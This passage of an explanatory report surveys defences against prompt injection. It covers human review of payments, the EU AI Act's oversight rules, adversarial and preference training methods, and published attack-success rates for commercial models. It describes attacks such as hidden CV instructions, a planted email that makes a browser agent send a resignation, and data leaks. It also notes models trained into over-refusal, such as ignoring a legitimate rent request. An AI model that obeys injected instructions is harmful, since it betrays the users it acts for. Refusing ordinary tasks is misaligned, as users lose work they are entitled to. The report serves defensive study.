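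Such disagreement can be useful if the company holds a payment whenever either clerk objects. It will then catch at least as many frauds as it would with one clerk, as long as the first clerk doesn't become less careful. But it will also hold more genuine payments and double the reviewing time to about 11 hours a day, so two reviewers make more sense for the few largest payments than for every alert.

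### Time limits and reviewers' welfare

A request for approval needs a deadline and a safe default. For example, if nobody answers a request to approve a payment by the end of the day, the payment should stay on hold and the request should go to another member of staff. If the system approved unanswered requests at the deadline, an attacker could succeed by sending an email on a public holiday.

The clerks also need limits on how many payments they review in a row. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests, and a clerk who spends three minutes on each payment would reach 50 in two and a half hours. Approving payments is different from approving commands, so the company shouldn't treat 50 as a fixed limit. It could compare how clerks do on planted tests at different times of day and rotate them before their detection rate falls.

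Managers can undo all of this by rewarding speed. Approving a payment takes seconds and pleases the supplier, while holding one may bring a complaint. Microsoft points out that an unnecessary escalation usually has minor consequences but a late one can have serious ones, and recommends a culture where people can raise concerns without fear of punishment. At the payment company, that would mean not blaming a clerk for a reasonable phone call that turns out to be unnecessary.

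Staff who review violent or sexual material need more than breaks, both because their employer has a duty to them and because exhausted reviewers make worse decisions. Microsoft suggests discussing the psychological effects before an incident, arranging coaching and support from colleagues, and learning from teams that moderate online content. Some of its teams use visual and spatial activities during breaks to reduce the effect of disturbing images.

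### Article 14 and the case against relying on oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, reject or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as images of their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

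Article 14 has been postponed along with the Act's other main requirements for high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products. It would probably cover David C's CV-scoring tool, but not the payment assistant.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He saw a more serious problem in that requiring a person to approve each decision can make a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the employee who approved the decision, although the agency chose the tool and the vendor built it.

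For example, suppose the CV-scoring tool often gives high scores to candidates who hide instructions in their CVs. The employer keeps using it because a recruiter approves every shortlist. But the recruiter sees only the scores and a summary, has 200 applications to process, and has no reason to suspect hidden text. The employer can say that a person made the decision, but the tool's fault has not been fixed.

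In the Act's defence, Article 14 is only one of several requirements. Providers must also manage risks and make their systems accurate and secure, so adding a reviewer doesn't excuse a tool that fails those requirements. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Research also shows that human review can help. Vaccaro and colleagues found a clear benefit when people were better at the task than the AI, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians corrected far more errors than they introduced.

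This reply answers the claim that oversight never works, but Green's proposal doesn't depend on that claim. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate for reviewers, so a provider could offer a stop button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether recruiters catch any bad outputs.

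Before it relies on the tool, an employer can test its recruiters with a set of CVs that includes manipulated ones, under the same time pressure and on the same screen as at work. If the recruiters catch only one in seven of the manipulated CVs, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the employer should redesign the review or stop using the tool.

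## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that attacks are less likely to produce a bad output, whereas filters and reviewers deal with the output after the model has produced it.

The method comes from image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture.

### The worst-case objective

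A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, look for parameters that give a low average loss even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

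- *θ* stands for the model's parameters.
- *x* is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and *y* is its correct label.
- *δ* is the attacker's change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- *L* is the loss.
- E is the average over all pairs of *x* and *y* in the data.

The inner "max" is an attack on the model, and the outer "min" is training. In practice, the developer alternates the two, finding the worst change to the input for the current parameters and then taking a training step on the changed input. The developer must repeat the search after each step because a different change may now be the worst.

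If the loss is small for the worst change in *S*, no change in *S* can fool the model. This guarantee depends on finding the worst change, and it doesn't cover changes outside *S*.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier multiplies two input values by the weights (2, −1) and adds the results. It outputs +1 if this score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For the input (1, 0.5), whose correct label is +1, the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is correct.

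If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.3, the most damaging change is to lower the first value, which has a positive weight, and raise the second, which has a negative one. The input becomes (0.7, 0.8) and the score falls to 0.6. If the attacker can change each value by up to 0.6, the input becomes (0.4, 1.1), the score falls to −0.3, and the answer flips.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that the worst change to a linear classifier's input always follows the signs of the weights. If each input value can change by up to *ε*, the score can get worse by up to *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here *ε* is 0.3 and the weights' absolute values are 2 and 1, so the score can get worse by up to 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9.

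This sum grows with the number of inputs. If an image has 1,000 values and the average size of a weight is 0.5, changing every value by 0.01 can shift the score by 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so training on random noise is a poor substitute for finding the worst change and training on that.

The table compares the original weights with another pair that gives the same score on the unchanged input.

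| Weights | Original score | Worst score, limit 0.3 | Worst score, limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.6 |

On this example, both pairs have the same ordinary loss, but the second has a lower worst-case loss because its weights are smaller in total.

A single training step already moves the weights in this direction. With a standard loss, log(1 + *e*^(−score)) for a label of +1, and a step size of 1, a step on the original input changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.18, −0.91). A step on the worst-case input (0.7, 0.8) changes them to about (2.25, −0.72). Before training, the attacker could flip the answer by changing each input value by just over 0.5. The required change rises to about 0.56 after the ordinary step and about 0.64 after the adversarial step.

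Neural networks have no such simple formula for the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues search for it. They start from a random allowed change, then repeatedly make a small adjustment to each pixel to raise the loss, returning to the allowed range whenever they leave it. For several images they did this from 100,000 starting points and reached similar losses each time. This suggests that the search gets close to the worst case, though they accept that it could miss a rare, much worse change.

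### Why text is harder

Attacks on text take much longer to find than attacks on images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace whole tokens in text, and the model's response to each replacement is hard to predict. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that one well-known search method needs over 30 minutes per example. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest such methods now take about a minute per example on one graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, the search would take about 320 hours on one GPU for the 19,157 training examples in *SecPO*, compared with more than a year at 30 minutes each.

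The set *S* also has no clear boundary. For images, a developer can limit how much each pixel may change and be fairly confident that the correct label stays the same. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, while adding three pages of irrelevant material may leave it unchanged. Someone who emails the payment assistant can write anything at any length, so a developer can't search all of *S* or describe it precisely. Low loss on the attacks that the developer tried therefore doesn't guarantee low loss on the others.

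The right response depends on who gave the instruction. If the finance manager tells the assistant to use a new account, it should probably do so, but it should not if the same sentence is hidden in a supplier's email.

### Training on successful attacks

The most direct adaptation is to collect successful attacks and train the model to respond correctly to them. The attacks come from red teaming, in which people or other models attack a system on the developer's behalf.

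The correct response to a jailbreak is usually a refusal, because the user has asked for something harmful. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusing is the wrong response to an indirect injection, because the user's request is harmless. The payment assistant has to ignore the instruction hidden in the invoice and still extract the amount.

He and colleagues describe two ways to train this behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer runs the model on the clean email and records its actions, then adds the injection to the email and trains the model to take the same actions. This means nobody has to write the correct answers by hand. But the model trains only on the recorded actions, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

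In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task and receives a reward. A simple reward is 1 if the model completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. This gives the model feedback on its own actions, but the feedback is crude, because an assistant that ignores the injection and then stops before proposing a payment gets the same 0 as one that pays the attacker. PIPETTE therefore adds feedback on individual tokens, which can discourage tokens that carry out the injected instructions and encourage those that the user's task needs.

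### Changing the numbers inside the model

Another approach, latent adversarial training, alters numbers inside the model instead of searching for words. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and transforms it in a series of layers. Because these numbers can change by small amounts, the developer can look for the worst change to them, much as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels.

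This search is faster, but the numbers it finds may not correspond to any text an attacker could write. Real attacks may also change the numbers by more than the limit allows.

The model can also learn to resist the artificial changes without becoming safer. Goodfellow and colleagues found that some image networks responded to changes in their hidden layers by making the values in those layers very large. Suppose a network multiplies its hidden values by ten and the next layer divides them by ten. Its answers stay the same, but a change of 0.3 to a hidden value has a tenth of the effect.

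In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues tried changing the embeddings to defend a model against prompt injection. This was faster than searching for words, but they did not find it effective. This is one team's experience with one type of attack, so the method may still work against jailbreaks or in deeper layers.

### Teaching an order of priority

The right response to an instruction depends on its source, so developers also train models to rank sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) ranks the system message first, then the user, and text returned by tools last. OpenAI has since added a separate level for application developers between the system and the user.

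Wallace and colleagues train the model on two kinds of lower-priority instruction. One kind, aligned instructions, fits the higher-priority ones, such as a user asking a car sales assistant to speak Spanish. To create examples of these, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, place the pieces at different priority levels, and train the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.

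Misaligned instructions conflict with higher-priority instructions or are unrelated to them. The model learns to answer as if it had never seen the misaligned instruction, or to refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. For web browsing, another model learns to plant instructions in search results, and the correct answer is the one given before those instructions were added.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) expresses the order of priority as a procedure. It starts with every possible response and goes down the levels, keeping only the responses that satisfy each level's instructions. If no remaining response satisfies a level's instructions, the procedure skips them.

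Applied literally, this rule has a gap. If nobody has told the payment assistant where to get account numbers, an email that says "use this account" doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction, so the assistant would follow it. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by treating every instruction that the model finds while browsing or using tools as misaligned. But genuine invoices also include payment instructions, which the assistant has to report as facts about the invoice.

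Later work refines the training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a five-level hierarchy and gives more weight to severe violations, such as a tool's output overriding a platform's safety rules. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how system and user instructions relate before answering.

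### Preference training against injected instructions

*StruQ* (2024) separates instructions from data in the model's input. Before the input reaches the model, software puts the developer's instruction in one marked section and outside material in another. Training then teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the first section. As with the labels that David C discusses, training doesn't guarantee that it will.

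StruQ trains the model to make the correct response more likely. If *x* is an input that contains an injection and *y*₊ is the correct response, the loss is

−log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*).

SecAlign also shows the model the response that the attacker wants. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data contains a description of a function that checks for prime numbers and an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The correct response is the function, and the undesirable one, *y*₋, answers the injected question. That question comes from another example in the same public dataset, so both responses already exist and nobody has to label anything.

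Chen and colleagues argue that the second response matters because a language model has so many possible outputs. When an image classifier with two labels makes one more likely, it must make the other less likely. But a language model with 100,000 possible tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, so raising the probability of one correct answer may do little to lower the probability of a particular bad one.

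SecAlign uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training with a fixed copy from before the training. Let *r*₊ be the probability of the correct response under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and let *r*₋ be the same ratio for the undesirable response. The loss is

−log *σ*(*β* log *r*₊ − *β* log *r*₋),

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) and *β* controls how strongly the old model restrains the new one. SecAlign sets *β* to 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the correct response twice as likely and the undesirable one a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.38.

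Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that the choice of training answers can make a model less useful. SecAlign used a public dataset whose answers came from an older model, so it also pushed newer models towards that model's style. In Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model writes both answers instead. It produces the correct response by answering the user's request without the injection, and the undesirable one by answering the injected request alone. Even an easily manipulated model can do this, because it never sees the two requests together.

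DPO discourages the new model from moving far from the old one, but the old model follows injected instructions. SecPO instead compares the new model's behaviour on the input with the injection to the old model's behaviour on the clean input, which is the behaviour the developer wants to preserve. As a result, training puts more weight on examples where the injection had most strongly pushed the old model towards the attacker's response.

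SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign are adversarial training only in a loose sense, because they use simple injections written in advance rather than searching for the most effective ones. SecPO's full version does search. For each example, an attacker model writes eight injections, another model scores how well they work on the current version of the defended model, and the attacker uses the scores to write eight more. After 30 rounds, training uses the best of the 240 attempts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this took 18 hours on 16 powerful GPUs. Other developers can reuse the resulting injections without repeating the search, but those injections target weaknesses in the first model and may miss weaknesses in their own models.

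### The continuous loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company repeats this process for a product already in use, an agent that operates a web browser:

1. An attacker model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. It learns through reinforcement learning which attacks succeed.
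2. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, giving priority to attacks that defeat the current one.
3. It releases the new version and uses the records to improve other safeguards, such as monitoring.
4. The attacker looks for weaknesses again.

In one simulated case, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to users.

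Guo and colleagues use a similar loop during training, but their attacker's parameters never change. The attacks still get harder because the attacker revises each one against a model that keeps improving.

### Using incident records

OpenAI also studies attacks on its products and has the loop imitate the techniques. A developer could add the payment company's three successful emails to such a loop if the company kept full records. The developer would first replace names and bank details with invented ones and rebuild the task in a test environment where no money can move.

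The rebuilt attack might work only about 2% of the time, as the original did, so the developer would need many runs to confirm that it works. An attacker model could then write variations of it, and the developer would train the assistant to respond to them with the same payment proposal it makes without the hidden text.

Incidents without an attacker can also provide training examples. If the assistant rejected a genuine invoice because it contained a sentence that resembled an instruction, the record can be used to teach the model to process the invoice. Someone should check every record before training, since an attacker could report harmless text as an attack, hoping the model will learn to ignore it.

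A company that uses a vendor's model usually can't retrain it, but it can report the attack to the vendor.

### Overfitting to known attacks

A model trained only on a thousand rewordings of the three emails might learn to resist one trick and remain open to others. Automated attackers can cause the same problem on a larger scale. He and colleagues compared two, RL-Hammer and PISmith. PISmith broke more of the training tasks, but in three of four comparisons, the model trained on its attacks was easier to defeat with new attacks than the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

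The likely reason is that an attacker rewarded only for success keeps using whatever already works. Rewarding varied wording doesn't solve this, because the attacker can change the capital letters or add irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead keeps a list of the strategies behind earlier successes, and a language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the list explains each new attack. The reward for novelty is

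success × (1 − rating),

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack with a rating of 0.9 therefore earns 0.1, while one with a rating of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The method depends on the language model's judgement of what counts as a new strategy.

Tests need the same variety. If the developer splits the rewordings evenly between the training and test sets, a good result may show only that the model recognises the wording. *SecPO* therefore trains with one search method and tests with others.

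### Learning to refuse or ignore too much

SecAlign placed every injected instruction at the end of the data, and a large model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned nothing, because the user's request was the last instruction. Meta-SecAlign put about half of the injections at the beginning instead, which raised the share of ordinary tasks the model completed in one test from 15.5% to 84.5%.

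Because the attack success rate doesn't reveal this fault, He and colleagues also measure how often the model completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

A model can also learn to refuse as a shortcut. If it often sees attackers ask for passwords, it may learn to refuse whenever a password appears. Guo and colleagues therefore include tasks that look forbidden but are not. In one, the system message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential, so refusing to disclose it counts as a failure. They also keep the tasks simple and grade them with short programs, so that low scores reflect mistakes about which instruction takes priority rather than hard problems or grading errors.

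Developers usually mix ordinary tasks into adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight, and Guo and colleagues added a small set of tasks such as writing and tool use.

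## Does adversarial training reduce manipulated outputs in practice?

Suppose the vendor of the payment assistant's model retrains it and reports half as many successful attacks. The training may not be the reason. The vendor may have moved to a stronger model at the same time, added a filter, or tested with attacks that the model had already seen. Good evidence needs five things:

- a comparison of the same model with and without the training
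- adaptive attacks, because fixed ones flatter the defence
- results after many attempts as well as after one
- kinds of attack that were absent from the training
- a measure of lost usefulness

Outputs also have to be graded correctly. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that a common grading method, searching for a telltale word, had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks, often because the word was part of a longer one.

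### Early results

In image recognition, adversarial training often made models less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Tsipras and colleagues showing that this trade-off is unavoidable in some settings. Suppose a picture has one feature that identifies the object 90% of the time and that an attacker can't change, and hundreds of faint clues that together identify it 99% of the time but that an attacker can reverse. A model that relies on the faint clues is more accurate until somebody attacks it. Adversarial training pushes the model to rely on the feature the attacker can't change, so it gets 90% right whether or not there is an attack.

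Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried the method on text at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to reject any sentence in which a story character was injured. Contractors then looked for injuries it missed, and the team retrained it on what they found. The average time contractors needed to find a missed injury rose from 20 minutes before this retraining to 44 minutes afterwards. With a tool that suggested wording changes, it rose from 13 minutes to 26.

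The team trained every version of the classifier on the same number of examples, so the gain came from the adversarial examples rather than extra data. On ordinary story text, the first and last versions each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so a test without attackers would have shown no improvement. Adversarial training did not measurably reduce the classifier's usefulness. Both versions rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences because the team had chosen a very strict threshold, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

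Some failures remained after training, but they tended to involve milder or only implied injuries. The contractors attacked the final classifier with the same tool that had supplied some of its adversarial training examples, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the classifier would have resisted a new method of attack.

### Open models before and after training

*Meta-SecAlign* makes the same kind of comparison for prompt injection. Chen and colleagues took Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and measured it before and after their training:

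| Attack success rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (SEP), fixed attacks | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| Tool use (InjecAgent), fixed attacks | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| Tool use (AgentDojo), fixed attacks | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| General instructions (AlpacaFarm), adaptive attack | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The model lost almost none of its usefulness. The largest drop in eight tests was 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37 on a web navigation test.

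The 47.1% in the last row turned out to be optimistic, even though that adaptive attack needs access to the model's weights, which a stranger emailing the payment company would not have. For *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues (an overlapping team) attacked models trained with the older method, using only the models' answers as feedback. The table gives their results for another open model, Qwen3.6-27B.

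| Test | Attempts | No added training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, search attack "Genetic" | 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| General instructions, search attack "TAP" | 800 | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| General instructions, trained attacker model | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 1 | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, search attack "Genetic" | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
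| DTaP (realistic agent tasks), fixed attacks | 1 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

In the two AgentDojo rows, the benefit of adversarial training depends heavily on the attacker. Meta-SecAlign cut the number of successful fixed attacks by more than 90%. When the attacker had 800 adaptive attempts per task, it succeeded on 65 of 80 tasks against the original model and 63 against the trained one. A company that relied on the first result alone would have gained almost no protection from a persistent attacker.

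SecPO did far better on the same tests, though its training had included none of the three adaptive methods. Its usefulness fell by at most 0.9 percentage points, on school maths problems. The 8.8% figure is 7 tasks out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 17%.

SecPO changed both the attacks used in training and the formula that training minimises, and Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each separately. Training on stronger attacks cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new formula cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The benefit of adversarial training in the strict sense therefore varies a lot from one attack to another, and a factor of 1.5 is small for such a demanding step.

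In some DTaP attacks, the injected instruction was close to the user's request. In one, the user wanted a medical diagnosis and the instruction was to give a plausible but wrong one. In 481 such cases, SecPO cut the attack success rate from 58.8% to 12.3%, well above the overall rate of 7.6% with SecPO. An instruction to pay a different account is also close to the payment assistant's real job, so 12.3% is probably the better guide for the company.

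This is the strongest published evidence in favour of adversarial training against prompt injection, but it has gaps. The researchers tested their own defence. Two of the three adaptive methods search for wording in a way broadly similar to the training method, and the third, a small model trained to attack, had only ten tries per example. The Qwen model ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, whereas many commercial agents reason before acting. The researchers also assumed that the software identifies untrusted text for the model.

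### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how the company trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks and then attacked it again. In the published tests, the attacker plants text in an email or calendar event to make Gemini leak the user's passport number. The same text has to work in conversations the attacker has never seen. The table shows the best text each method found.

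| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google reports an average reduction in attack success of about 47%. The table shows that this is in percentage points, with the average rate falling from 89% to 42%. But an attacker will use the most effective method available, and the highest success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email and only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar.

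The training data included the email tool but not the calendar, which suggests that the protection transferred poorly to a new tool. Beam Search doesn't fit this explanation, because its attacks failed completely on the calendar. It produces strings of odd-looking tokens, while the other two methods write ordinary language. The model may have learned to resist strange text in general and persuasive text only in familiar settings.

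Adding a warning to the prompt after the untrusted text worked better than adversarial training on the hardest case, TAP attacks on the calendar, and took much less effort. The warning cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% with the older Gemini 2.0, which had not been adversarially trained, and to 6.2% with Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably suits this simple test too well. It also tells the model not to disclose private information, even though a user may sometimes want it to.

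Google also replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5, so without the adaptive tests Google would have thought Gemini 2.5 much safer than it was. Many published defences have proved considerably weaker in adaptive evaluations than in tests with fixed attacks.

The Gemini study meets only some of the conditions for good evidence. It compares two model generations rather than one model with and without adversarial training, and it used the same three attack methods for training and testing. To assess usefulness, it reports that Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. That makes a large loss of usefulness unlikely, but it doesn't show how the model would have scored without adversarial training.

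### OpenAI's browser agent and GPT-Red

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025. Within days, according to Fortune (2025), users had posted examples of successful prompt injections. These were demonstrations, not attacks with known victims. In December, OpenAI announced that it had given all Atlas users an adversarially trained version of the agent and strengthened the safeguards around the model in the same update. The announcement shows that OpenAI's automated attacker found new weaknesses, but not how many the training removed, and it gives no attack success rate from before or after the update. The company says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

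Much more detail came in July 2026 from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attacker model that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. The researchers call this training the largest documented safety training run. To test the result, they withheld from training the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each field, and the whole field of agentic coding. On this material, GPT-5.6's success rate rose above 50% everywhere and reached 89% at best. The model therefore still failed in between 11% and nearly half of cases, although grading errors account for some of these failures.

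Other results look better. GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts on scenarios from a 2025 public contest, with OpenAI's other safeguards switched off. When the team replayed attacks people had written for that contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. In one hard category of direct injection, it resisted 95.9% of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, an earlier model trained against weaker attackers.

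None of these results compares GPT-5.6 with a copy that had no adversarial training. The replayed attacks were static, and the attacker in the under-4% test was the model that had produced the training data. The results also include no corresponding figures for any loss of usefulness.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about the training itself. Wallace and colleagues trained a small model from the GPT-5 series against three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could refine each attack, and one that learned alongside the defender. The model trained against the learning attacker was the most robust on tests not used in training. This supports OpenAI's continuous loop, at least for direct injections.

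The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Same model with and without | Adaptive attacks | Many attempts | Unseen attack types | Usefulness measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, as time spent | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, *Meta-SecAlign* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, *SecPO* | Yes | Yes | Up to 800 | Mostly | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | No | Yes | Thousands of queries to find one text | New tool only | Leaderboard only |
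| OpenAI, Atlas | No | Used in training | No figures | No figures | No figures |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red | Small model only | Yes | Partly | New scenarios, mostly the same attacker | Not in the main results |

### Figures for commercial models

AI companies publish most of their prompt injection figures in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. The next table combines figures from Anthropic's cards with figures from OpenAI's and Google's papers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports the browser results, and an earlier VentureBeat article reports the results for Opus 4.6.

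| Model | Setting | Attempts | Without other safeguards | With other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (May 2025) | Calendar, passport number | One text, found with 2,160 queries | 94.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | 1 | 50.7% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 1 | 5.9% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
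| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Tools, attacks by GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Under 4% | |

The attacks and tasks differ between rows, so the table is not a ranking. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and services such as email. It also reports the share of attacks the model resisted, so a high number is good, whereas a high number in Anthropic's cards is bad.

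Anthropic's card for Opus 5 does put several companies' models through one test, a benchmark from Gray Swan. Schneier and The Decoder give the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
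| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran the comparison and ranked first, so the results call for some caution. The Decoder reports rates as high as 92% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in an older version of this kind of test.

In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which agrees with OpenAI's figure of "under 4%". Anthropic's 20.0% figure is higher because it gives the attacker 15 attempts. But OpenAI reports clear gains with each new model, while Anthropic found almost no difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

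One likely reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it with GPT-Red. The model may have become much better at resisting that attacker and only slightly better at resisting others. Differences in settings, such as how long each model reasoned before acting, could also explain it. Finding out would require running both companies' attacks on both models under the same conditions.

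### Why a newer model's lower rate doesn't prove that training worked

Published attack success rates for a model and its successor do not show how much adversarial training helped, because the models also differ in size, training data, reasoning and much else. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against the old model and 20% of the time against the new one. Without adversarial training, attacks on the new model might have succeeded 60% of the time, because it is better at following all instructions, including an attacker's. The training would then have reduced the rate by 40 percentage points. But the rate might have been only 25% without the training, because the new model reasons better about who wrote what, and the reduction would then be 5 points.

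More capable models can be either easier or harder to manipulate. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues tested three Llama models without adversarial training, and the most capable one was the easiest to manipulate on every test. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater abilities partly cancelled the benefit of its adversarial training. Among OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, however, the most capable one, Sol, was the hardest to manipulate. Luna, another of the three, was manipulated more than twice as often as Sol.

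Safeguards outside the model also make it harder to tell whether the model itself has improved. They cut the rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5%, a much bigger change than the one from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8. With the safeguards on and the model's reasoning off, the rate was zero in all 129 test environments. Opus 5 later scored zero in 129 browser scenarios, but if these are the same ones, that score is weaker evidence of a better model.

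OpenAI says its products also have several layers of defense, including automatic monitoring, link checks, sandboxing (running software where it can't affect anything else) and requests for confirmation. If fewer attacks succeed against the whole product, any of these layers could be responsible.

A developer can solve part of the problem by testing in stages, which separates the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic published separate rates for the model alone, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones, all against an adaptive attacker. To isolate the effect of the training as well, the company would have to train two copies of a model, one with the adversarial examples and one without, and publish both results. That is expensive for a commercial-scale model, but the experiments on Llama and Qwen show that it is practical for smaller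 ones.

### When both sides spend more

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines whether training for longer would be enough to improve a disappointing result, using language models of many sizes on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computing power for the same gain.

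The study also compared how much compute the defender and attacker used. At every model size, when the defender increased its training compute, the attacker could cancel the gain by increasing its own compute by a smaller factor. For instance, if the compute the attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The trend across model sizes suggests that defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but none of the models had reached that point.

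Spam detection is much simpler than running an agent, so these ratios may not apply to the payment assistant. Still, they make it risky to assume that a bigger training run will solve the problem. GPT-5.6, for example, came out of OpenAI's largest documented safety effort, yet one in five attacks still got through within 15 attempts.

### Independent tests and real incidents

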